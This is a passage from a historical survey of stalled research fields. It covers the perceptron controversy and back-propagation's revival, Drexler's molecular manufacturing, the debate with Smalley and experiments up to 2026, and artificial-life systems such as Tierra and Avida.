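David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review. He said that no enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine a typical perceptron. He called it a "temporary handhold" that Minsky and Papert had treated as the finished structure. He also pointed out that people can't see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and readers could hardly tell apart the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons*, one connected and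 one not.

Block's point about human sight is fair if the aim is to model the brain, as Rosenblatt had said his was. In a 1960 answer reprinted in *perceptron*, a book of poems and documents about him (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), he said he wanted to understand human learning and to study networks that "include biological nervous systems as a subclass". The point is weaker against the closely related problem of telling a figure from its background. People do that easily, and in 1962 Rosenblatt had listed it among the "most baffling impediments" to his theory.

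Widrow told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove that it couldn't do anything. He thought the results were good mathematics but irrelevant, because his group was already working with far more complicated networks. That was true, but his group had not found a reliable way to train them. The most important question in 1969 was whether such a method existed, and both sides had only expectations about the answer.

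### Why the field stalled

The first departures came before the book, so it can't have caused them. The Army's last contract for Minos ended in January 1966, and the group was already turning to the robot project that year. Widrow said he changed direction around the time Hoff left for Intel, "about 1965 or 1966". Intel didn't exist until 1968, so he misremembered some detail, but a 1967 paper on adaptive antennas by him and his colleagues supports the rough date.

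Minsky had already been raising his objections for years. In a 1961 survey of AI he wrote that randomly wired networks could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts". He argued with Rosenblatt at conferences and occasionally advised the Stanford Research Institute group as a consultant. Rosen complained that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", and Olazaran thinks it likely that Minsky influenced the group's change of direction. But Rosen himself said they stopped because money was running out and each improvement was harder to get than the last.

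The lack of a training method is the best-supported cause of the stall. Widrow gave it as his reason for leaving, Rosen called it the most critical problem, and Hawkins and Nilsson described it in print before anyone had a motive to rewrite the history.

Hardware limits slowed the research. Early in the project, the Minos group had no computer on which to simulate a network, so they had to build the network before they could study it. A computer arrived only in June 1964. Rosenblatt called his own motor-driven weights an "intolerable" solution for very large machines. But a bigger machine would not have supplied a dependable general training method, which nobody had even for the exclusive-or network, which has only five connections.

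Symbolic AI, in which researchers write explicit rules and symbols into a program, had far more money than perceptron research. The historian James Fleck estimated that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Most of it went to MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, which also had the computers. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said his office's grants were $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

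Rosenblatt's own budget is harder to establish. In a memorial speech, his head of division, Richard O'Brien, said that Rosenblatt had enjoyed "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" until the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research money. The speech is weak evidence for a budget, and the sum fits badly with Denicoff's figure unless Rosenblatt held several grants at once. The amendment also came too late to explain much, since it applied to the 1970 budget. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before the book appeared.

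The unequal funding may have resulted partly from the technical problems. Marshall Yovits, who had backed Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless. He recalled that investigators began to lose interest once they had seen the device work in a simple way. He was speaking some 25 years later, but he had no obvious reason to belittle Rosenblatt.

Rosenblatt drowned in a sailing accident on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday. In his last years he was still building perceptrons, including one called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak. When he died, the field lost the person with the strongest reason to answer Minsky and Papert, though his death came too late to explain the stall.

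The book probably did more to prolong the lull in perceptron research than to start it. Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". He was surely claiming too much, since two of the three main groups had already gone. Stephen Grossberg's account is better evidence. He taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, kept working on neural networks, and remembered the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility on everyone who stayed in the field. A newcomer in 1970 would have found a famous book against the subject, little money for it, and few people to learn it from.

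Unlike cybernetics, perceptron research had a shared method, the learning rule, and Rosenblatt had a theorem about when it worked. The field still stalled because its researchers all reached the limit of the method at about the same time, and most of them had other work they could move to.

### Work under other names

Widrow's group moved the learning rule to problems that a single unit could handle. An adaptive antenna, for example, can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct distortion on telephone lines and to cancel echoes, and by the end of the 1980s even the cheapest modems had a chip that ran the rule. Widrow described such a device as a neural network with one neuron. His group had meanwhile changed what "adaline" stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element", because neural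 networks had become unpopular. The learning rule became a profitable part of engineering, but this work made no progress on how to train several layers.

Other researchers modelled the brain more closely, and more of them worked in Europe and Japan than before. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections arrange themselves into orderly maps. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States studied associative memory, in which a network recovers a whole pattern from part of it. Grossberg worked on networks that learn without a trainer, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari continued their work in Japan. These researchers published more in neuroscience and psychology than in AI. Many of them hardly knew one another's work, and few people outside research had heard of them.

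That began to change in 1979, when Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied vision in Britain, organised a small meeting at La Jolla in California. Anderson wanted the meeting because people were doing the same thing without knowing it. A Parallel Distributed Processing group formed at the University of California, San Diego, in 1981. About once a year until 1984, some of its members met a few outsiders for what Jerome Feldman called "very tough but intellectually supportive" discussions. The group brought together people who had kept neural networks going through the 1970s and psychologists such as David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, who had grown dissatisfied with the symbolic tradition they had worked in. Norman wanted a theory of the mind that could cope with errors and missing information, which the networks could handle but the symbolic programs he knew couldn't.

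### The revival

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a network whose connections are equally strong in both directions behaves like a physical system that settles into a state of low energy. Each stored memory is a low point, and the network settles into the nearest one. This let physicists approach the subject with familiar ideas, but it didn't solve the training problem that Widrow had failed to solve.

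Back-propagation extends Widrow and Hoff's rule to hidden units, for which the training examples give no correct output. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small, calculable change in the output. The trainer can then work backwards from the error. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden unit has a weight of −2 to the output. If the output is too high, a little more activity in the hidden unit would lower it, so the rule changes the hidden unit's incoming weights to make it more active. Paul Werbos had described the procedure in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but few people noticed until Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986. It also appeared that year as a chapter in the group's two *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes.

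Back-propagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, since training can end with poor weights. So researchers did not get the powerful convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had mentioned. They accepted a method that, like Widrow's 1962 procedure, usually worked in experiments, but it worked on much larger networks.

Computing had also become much cheaper. Terrence Sejnowski, a member of the group, estimated in 1987 that its cost had fallen about tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, a calculation in 1986 cost about a ten-thousandth of what it had in 1966. Researchers could simulate a network in an afternoon, whereas the Minos group had needed years to build one. Interest in parallel computers was growing too. Feldman and Dana Ballard had argued in 1982 that the brain must recognise a face in about 100 steps, because a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond and a person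 recognises a face in a few hundred milliseconds, while the AI programs of the day took millions of steps.

Symbolic AI was booming commercially in the early 1980s, helped by a large Japanese computing programme and the American and British responses to it. Neural networks came back anyway, because they had a new method and cheap machines to run it on, and because they promised progress where symbolic programs were weakest, as in recognising speech and images.

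The revival also changed how people told the story of 1969. In the 1970s people commonly believed that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks in general to be a dead end. By the late 1980s many short histories gave a simpler account, in which Rosenblatt promised too much, Minsky and Papert showed that he had, funding moved to symbolic AI, and neural network research stalled until the early 1980s. Olazaran calls versions like this the "popular history" and objects that Rosenblatt had published the limits of his own machine years earlier, and that the reaction to his publicity was itself a move in the dispute.

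Symbolic AI was hyped too. In 1970 a *Life* article about a robot from Rosen's group quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Olazaran's impression is that the article helped the group get funding. If so, exaggeration alone doesn't explain why perceptron research lost its funding.

Minsky and Papert later revised their accounts of *Perceptrons*. In 1981 Minsky's only complaint about the book was that it had been "too good", because it left nothing for students to do. In 1988, with back-propagation well established, Papert wrote that more than half of the book consisted of findings in favour of perceptrons, and that AI researchers had used it as "a proof that neural nets were universally bad". That year Minsky reportedly told a neural network conference that he regretted the book's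 chilling effect.

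## Molecular manufacturing and the redefinition of nanotechnology

Since the 1980s, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler has proposed building objects by moving reactive molecules into place with atomic precision. Unlike perceptron researchers, who had machines they could test, he relied on calculations. He called this approach nanotechnology, but by the time governments were spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology, the word mostly meant something else, and he renamed his goal molecular manufacturing.

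The evidence comes mainly from a published controversy, a law and an official review. These are good sources for what people claimed in public and when, but weaker evidence of their motives. Much of the commentary comes from Drexler's allies.

### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. If a molecule has two identical sites, chemists cannot easily make the reaction happen at only one of them. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot so that the new bond forms there. He published the idea in a scientific journal in 1981 and presented it to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He gave the technical version in his MIT doctoral thesis, which became the book *Nanosystems* (1992).

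The two books describe rather different machines. *Engines of Creation* is about "assemblers", tiny devices that could bond atoms in almost any stable pattern and copy themselves. *Nanosystems* describes a desk-sized factory. Conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, which would join them into small parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger ones. Drexler later told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that his proposal did not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

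He expected such a factory to be fast because the parts of small machines have less distance to travel. If two arms move at the same speed and one is a millionth as long, the short arm finishes its stroke in a millionth of the time. Each short arm carries a much smaller load, but a kilogram of machinery contains correspondingly more of them, so output per kilogram also rises a millionfold.

*Nanosystems* estimates that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and that a system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation places one atom, a device places 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so the job takes 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. A diamond cube with 10¹⁰ atoms is about 400 nanometres (billionths of a metre) on each side. If a device and its share of the conveyors,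 motors and computers weigh less than that cube, the factory can make more than its own weight in three hours, and its product could be another factory.

The conclusion depends heavily on achieving a million operations a second with very few errors. Drexler argued for both the speed and the low error rate using transition-state theory, the standard way of calculating how fast reactions go. He claimed that for suitably chosen molecules the steps could be as reliable as switching operations in a computer, but nobody had built a device that could test this.

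### The exchange with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Smalley was also a leading advocate of government funding for nanoscale research. He argued against assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001, and Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and three more in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

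Smalley originally objected that, to control a reaction, a machine would need fingers to hold every atom that takes part. He argued that these fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and that they would be too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) also work without such fingers.

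Smalley said that the same problem would apply to larger building blocks, which contain more atoms to control, but he mostly responded to the mention of enzymes. He agreed that a machine using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. If the machine worked without water, he asked what chemistry it would use, since chemists had not found it in centuries of looking.

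Drexler answered that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming swarms of robots. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as solvents and random motion do in a flask. Holding the molecules in the right alignment would speed up the reaction, and keeping them away from everything else would prevent most unwanted reactions. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the molecules or their positions, or make something else.

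I think Smalley's best argument is in his last letter. During a reaction many atoms shift together along a particular path, and pushing two molecules at each other in a few directions doesn't put them on that path. Something will react, he wrote, but usually not in the way you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of conditions and products would "actually work reliably".

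They were partly arguing about different books. Smalley wrote about the self-replicating "nanobot" of *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler defended the factory of *Nanosystems*. The finger objection fails against the factory, and the claim about water was too strong. In a letter that the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reprints, Drexler said that he knew of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would endorse the argument that water is essential. (Drexler had co-founded the institute, so it was hardly neutral.)

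Only experiments could settle the objection about the short list, and neither man offered any. Drexler cited calculations that he said had survived ten years of scrutiny, and Smalley cited the general experience of chemists. Nobody had tried a series of positioned reactions and counted how many gave the intended product.

### What "nanotechnology" came to mean

Besides his objections from chemistry, Smalley opposed Drexler because he thought fear of self-replicating assemblers endangered public support for research. *Engines of Creation* had warned that such assemblers could threaten life on Earth, and an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in 2002 had spread the fear. Smalley ended the exchange by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

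The US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the first of the regular reviews that Congress required. The initiative coordinates federal agencies' spending but doesn't award grants itself, and officials define its subject largely by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. By that definition, a new sunscreen particle in that range is nanotechnology however it was made, whereas Drexler had used the word for a method of making things. Keiper had already written of the word's "strange dual meaning" in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003).

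Congress kept the ambiguity when it wrote the programme into law. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) defined nanotechnology as the science and technology for understanding, measuring, manipulating and manufacturing at the atomic, molecular and supramolecular levels, a definition that covers both Drexler's factory and most of chemistry.

A change to one clause of the bill mattered more to Drexler. Keiper (2005) reported that an early version called for a "study on molecular manufacturing". The final act instead asked for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could make materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules come together by themselves, as water molecules do in ice, so the new wording left out the positioning machines that were the point of Drexler's proposal. Yet the act also asked for a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly,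 and listed self-replicating machines among the topics.

In 2004 The New Atlantis, the magazine Keiper edited, blamed the change on the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group. It was sympathetic to Drexler and claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him, so its view of who was responsible calls for some caution. The act itself confirms the final wording. The printed exchange with Smalley can't have caused the change, because both houses had passed the bill by 20 November 2003 and the letters appeared on 1 December.

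The act authorised about $810 million for five agencies in 2005, rising to about $1.02 billion in 2008, or $3.7 billion over the four years. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy accounted for 87% of the total. These amounts were ceilings that Congress set before deciding the actual budgets, and they excluded military and medical research. In early 2005, The New Atlantis predicted that all federal spending on nanotechnology would exceed $1 billion that year.

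Very little of this seems to have gone to molecular manufacturing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone, a scientist at MIT, said that the initiative had mostly funded small extensions of existing chemistry and materials science, such as new nanoparticles. He knew of no focused effort on molecular manufacturing at the time. He thought the early vision had inspired the programme, but that fear of "grey goo", in which replicating machines consume the planet, had pushed it towards safer projects. He stressed that he was not an expert on the history.

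Drexler's field did not suffer a sudden loss of funding, because it never had much. Chemists and materials scientists took the name "nanotechnology", and a small group around the Foresight Institute was left with Drexler's idea. In cybernetics, by contrast, other fields took the ideas and left the name to a small society.

### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

In February 2005, the National Research Council held a workshop on the feasibility of molecular manufacturing. Keiper reported that one speaker, David Berube of the University of South Carolina, who was writing a book about nanotechnology hype, thought the technology was at least 50 years away.

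Congress had asked only about self-assembly. The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and moderately complex devices, then chose to consider the broader question of machines that build complex systems with molecular precision. Drexler therefore got much of the independent review he had asked for, although Congress had dropped it from the bill.

The National Research Council committee explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough because it cannot correct errors. Each added part brings another chance of an error, so beyond some size almost every product has a fault. Factories and living cells get around this by sorting parts, restricting how they can move and repairing mistakes, and Drexler's machines would need to do the same.

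The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. Researchers could already use a scanning probe, a very fine tip held just above a surface, to knock single hydrogen atoms off silicon. Chip factories were then making features 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated, without calling it a forecast, that if this width halved every five years, it would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years. (Eight halvings of 90 nanometres give 0.35 nanometres, about the distance between neighbouring atoms on a silicon surface.)

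The committee found it difficult to reach a view on Drexler's factories because so few of the key ideas had been demonstrated in experiments. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but the tools for building the machines did not exist, and his arguments did "not yet constitute a research strategy". The committee said the speed, accuracy and efficiency the machines could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory, and suggested starting with a few basic experiments that would be useful in their own right.

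People on both sides could find support in the National Academies report. The Foresight Institute covered it in a post titled *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, which is accurate but incomplete. By asking for the first experiments 20 years after *Engines of Creation*, the committee also implied that the field had produced almost none.

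Foresight and the research organisation Battelle produced the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* in 2007 to supply the missing strategy. The roadmap proposed to reach the factories in stages. Researchers would start with what they could already make, such as designed proteins, folded DNA and atoms placed by scanning probes, and use these to build simple machines that could then build better ones. Drexler had sketched the same route in his second letter to Smalley. DNA nanotechnology, the craft of folding DNA into designed shapes, did grow, but nobody had planned its development backwards from a factory. Marblestone described its progress as the almost random result of many separate projects.

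### Publicity, chemists and cryonics

Muehlhauser suggests that the advocates partly brought their isolation on themselves. They wrote for a wide public before they had done much technical work, and the press took notice. Chemists resented that an unproven idea got more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money. The advocates also wrote dismissively about chemistry, the field from which they could most easily have recruited, and chemists responded by keeping them out.

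Muehlhauser sees the same pattern in cryonics, where the evidence of exclusion is more specific. According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists, who study living matter at low temperatures, called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Cryobiologists' societies changed their bylaws to bar cryonicists from membership. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels and urged a California regulator of funeral homes to shut cryonics organisations down. Muehlhauser notes that Darwin was on one side of this quarrel. The known acts against nanotechnology are milder: the initiative largely left Drexler out, the study disappeared from the bill, and Smalley wrote his articles.

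Some details don't fit the explanation well. Drexler published a journal article five years before his popular book, so he did not simply go to the public first, though one article is not much technical work. Publicity also brought people into nanotechnology. Smalley, who became the most damaging critic of molecular manufacturing, told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology".

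Muehlhauser calls his account a rough impression, based partly on private conversations with early advocates of molecular nanotechnology. He isn't sure that the quarrels affected the growth of either field, and he accepts that doubts about the central claims may be the whole explanation.

That simpler account has considerable support. Chemists could avoid a project whose tools don't exist without being hostile to it, and the review committee took the idea seriously but couldn't find the experiments to judge it by. Marblestone also thought that the basic tools and knowledge were missing in 2003, but he added that the controversy drove researchers into other areas and that many feared for their careers. The two explanations can reinforce each other, because without experiments researchers have little evidence to offer hostile scientists in neighbouring fields, and when hostility keeps new researchers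 away, fewer experiments get done.

Calling the idea "doubtful" is different from calling it "premature," however. If it was only premature, the experiments should start to work once the instruments are good enough, but better instruments would not have helped much if Smalley was right about the short list.

### Experiments up to 2026

Those experiments have now begun. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, published two sets of results in 2026. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle are among the authors. Drexler had said in 2003 that Merkle had explored such machinery on a computer.

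The company uses an unusual form of scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the small electric current that crosses the gap. The tip is a poor tool for chemistry because the exact arrangement of atoms at its end is hard to control. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a microscope that instead moves a flat-topped silicon chip opposite a surface on which identical molecules stand as the sharp points. Each molecule first acts as a probe to image the chip and then reacts with it, so the object under construction grows on the chip.

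In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) transferred a pair of carbon atoms from a molecule to a chosen spot on a silicon chip. The molecule is a small cage of atoms on three legs, with the carbon pair attached on top through a germanium atom and capped with iodine. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269°C). They covered the silicon with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon. They knocked off the iodine with a voltage, set the voltage to zero, and moved the chip towards the molecule in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. When the carbon bonded to the silicon, they pulled the chip away, which broke the bond to germanium and left the carbon on the chip.

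They repeated this nine times to draw an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also placed one pair on top of another to make a chain of four.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen. It left its carbon behind only about half the time, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. When the chip retreats, it strains several bonds until one breaks. The carbon–germanium bond takes 5.21 electronvolts to break and the carbon–silicon bond 5.18, so small differences in position can change the result. They then replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly (5.49 electronvolts), and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time.

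| Intended result | Surface | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a carbon pair | Silicon with prepared sites | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Add a second pair beside it | Same | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | Same | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the neighbouring pair too | Same | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Add a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
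| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

The 2003 exchange lacked these counts. Smalley was wrong that controlled chemistry of this kind needs a liquid. His prediction that most attempts would give the wrong reaction was roughly right for bare silicon, where nearly half did. Drexler replied that an engineer could change the molecules or the conditions. The company did this next, and it worked. But the only reliable reactions so far are removing hydrogen, adding carbon pairs and removing silicon, all on one kind of silicon surface.

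This work is still very far from what *Nanosystems* proposed. Drexler wanted over a million operations a second, while Cowie and colleagues take a new image after every 50-picometre step. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without a mistake about once in a thousand tries. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The researchers can remove some stray silicon atoms, which is a beginning of error correction. They still rely on voltages to prepare the site and uncap the tool, and they identify their products by comparing microscope images with simulations.

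The results revive mechanosynthesis as a subject for experiments, which is roughly what the review committee asked for in 2006, but not the programme to build factories that build other factories. Employees of a single company wrote the 2026 papers, and the work will become a field only if other laboratories take up the method.

These experiments also suggest that at least the first step of Drexler's argument was premature rather than wrong. They can't show whether the quarrel with chemists delayed the field. Researchers at the University of Illinois were already removing chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon in the 1990s, so someone with money and a few willing chemists might have started on these experiments well before 2025.

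## Artificial life since 1987

Artificial life is a field that studies life by building lifelike processes in software, robots or chemistry. Drexler wanted to build self-copying machines out of molecules, and by 1991 a biologist in artificial life had a population of self-copying computer programs running. The field's conference papers, journal, list of open problems and survey about its own failures form a frank record, but enthusiasts wrote most of it.

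### Langton's programme

According to Rasmussen, Raven and colleagues (2003), in *Collective Intelligence of the Artificial Life Community*, the computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the name "artificial life" at a 1985 conference in Los Alamos. In 1987 he organised the first conference called "Artificial Life". Scattered specialists had already worked on the field's questions for decades. An early example is von Neumann's mathematical self-copying machine, from the cybernetics years.

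Langton wanted to study life as it could be as well as life as it is. All organisms on Earth are presumably related, so biologists have only one example of life and can't tell which of its features any form of life must have and which are accidents of Earth's history. A second example, even an artificial one, might help. This assumes that life depends more on organisation than on material. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* illustrates the assumption with a thought experiment by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. If someone put the whole biosphere in a blender, the same molecules would be there for a while, but nothing would be alive.

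Langton also held the stronger view that if simulated molecules organised themselves into things that eat, reproduce and evolve, those things would be alive. Hayles, a literary scholar, asked how anyone in the late twentieth century could believe that of computer code. Much of the research doesn't depend on whether such things are alive, because a simulation can test an idea about evolution either way.

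### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer that runs as a program on a real one. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, put a single program of 80 instructions into a memory with room for about 60,000. The program measures itself, obtains a free block of memory and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. Each copy gets its own virtual processor, and the processors take turns. Occasional errors change the code. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, without anyone scoring them.

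Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it, so Ray designed a more forgiving language. It has only 32 instructions and uses no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern of markers. A jump followed by the pattern 0001, for example, goes to the nearest 1110. Ray also let each program write only to its own block of memory, although it could run code in other blocks. In an experiment the year before, programs had copied code into one another until no working copier survived.

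Parasites, which were among the first things to evolve, had lost almost half their code, including the part that does the copying. When a parasite tried to jump to the missing part, the search found the same pattern in a neighbour, and the parasite's processor ran the neighbour's code. *parasites* (Ray, 1996) explains that a parasite reproduced almost twice as fast as its host because it had about half as much code to copy. Some hosts then became immune, and some parasites got around the immunity.

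Other programs exploited the parasites in turn. Ray's *hyper-parasites* describes one that differed from the original ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor entered the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept the processor and reset its record of which creature to copy, so it began making hyper-parasites. The parasites died out, leaving a population of programs closely related to one another. According to *social hyper-parasites*, some of these could copy themselves only when next to others of their kind, and cheats soon exploited them.

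Some programs also got shorter. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, while the largest had more than 23,000 instructions.

Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal types that he dated to about 600 million years ago. He admitted that Tierra fell far short of it. But instruction sets like Tierra's can in principle carry out any computation, which he took to suggest that evolving programs could reach any level of complexity.

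### The Avida experiment

Avida, a later system, also has self-copying programs, but it gives them extra processor time for performing logic operations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution produces features that need many parts to work.

Avida has 26 instructions, and only one of them, nand, does any logic. It compares two strings of bits and gives 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. The experiment rewarded nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, gives 1 wherever the two strings agree, and it takes at least five nand operations. If A is 0011 and B is 0101, one way to do it is:

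1. A nand B gives 1110.
2. A nand the result of step 1 gives 1101.
3. B nand the result of step 1 gives 1011.
4. Step 2 nand step 3 gives 0110.
5. Step 4 nand itself gives 1001, which is EQU.

Step 1 is itself a rewarded function and doubles a program's energy supply, which the program uses for processor time. Step 4 produces another rewarded function, XOR, which multiplies the supply by 16. EQU multiplies it by 32.

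Each of 50 populations began with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but do no logic. Programs earned rewards for performing logic functions, and after nearly 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's speed, 23 populations had evolved a complex function called EQU. In another 50 populations only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it, even though they tried more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. The difference between that rate (34%) and the original 46% is small enough to be chance. So evolving EQU depended on rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

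Lenski and colleagues could also trace every ancestor of the winning programs, which biologists can rarely do with living things. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 steps of mutation. The mutation one step earlier had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU stopped working when the experimenters reversed it. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation from the step before.

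They anticipated the objection that rewarding the simpler functions had made the result too easy to get. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that populations not rewarded for the simpler functions had failed to evolve the complex one. This is a good answer in theory, but the experiment can't show how often such stages occur in nature.

Avida's experiments are easier to interpret than Tierra's because the researchers chose the rewards. But Ray had called simulations with built-in goals "dead ended". Once an Avida program performs all nine rewarded functions, it can improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

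### Why the novelty stops

Open-ended evolution means evolution that keeps producing new things, as life on Earth appears to do. Ray made it part of his definition of life and said that Tierra had it. According to a reference entry from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, Tierra did not fulfil this claim and eventually stops producing new things, as do other digital evolution systems. The entry gives no data, but people in the field said much the same. *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (2000), which Ray wrote with Bedau, McCaskill and others, said that many thought digital life "falls far short" of the full potential of evolution.

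Part of the reason may be that these worlds are too simple. In Tierra, programs succeed mainly by copying themselves quickly, and shorter programs copy faster. On Earth, organisms make up much of one another's environment and keep changing it. Parasites had this effect in Tierra for a while, but everything there still survived by copying short strings of code.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure open-endedness. A common definition is the continual production of novelty, complexity or both, but one can rise while the other falls. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that Tierra produced tens of thousands of different self-copying programs, so it would score high on novelty by a count of new programs. But one Tierra lineage shrank from 80 instructions to 22, which made it simpler if complexity is measured by length. A test of what programs can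 do, like Avida's, needs a list of abilities written in advance, so it will miss any ability that nobody thought of.

Without a measure of open-ended evolution, two groups can't tell whose system goes further, so the field lacks a shared method for its central question. The first workshop on the subject, which Taylor, Bedau and colleagues reported on in *Open-Ended Evolution*, took place in York in July 2015, more than 20 years after Tierra was created.

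### "Fact-free science"

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith twice spent a week at the Santa Fe Institute, the main centre for artificial life. In *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995), he called the subject "basically a fact-free science" and said that the only fact anyone mentioned on his last visit was one he had mentioned himself. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found the institute, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which a researcher assumes that a simulation is a good model of something in nature because the two look alike.

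Kauffman, a former student of Maynard Smith, partly agreed. He said that at some point artificial life drifts into computer games, art forms and toys, but that his own simulations nearly always tried to explain something in the world. Langton suggested that science might become more "poetic", which hardly answers the complaint. The first issue of the journal *Artificial Life* included a more practical reply, *Artificial Life as a Tool for Biological Inquiry*, which reviews models built for biological problems and proposes further problems to model, such as why sex evolved and persists.

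Maynard Smith may have meant to improve the field rather than dismiss it. In an email titled *Re*, Harper (1996) quotes the institute's summary of a friendly debate in which Maynard Smith made the same complaint and Kauffman answered, "Now that's a fact!" Harper doubted that anyone would keep coming back to a field they thought was bogus.

People inside the field evidently shared the critics' worries. At the 2000 conference, Rasmussen and colleagues asked participants to name the field's most significant failures. The most common answers were a lack of theoretical or experimental rigour (45 responses), no agreement on which problems to work on (39) and weak links to other sciences (31). Only 71 of about 240 participants replied, and about half of those were students and postdoctoral researchers, so the exact ranking may not mean much.

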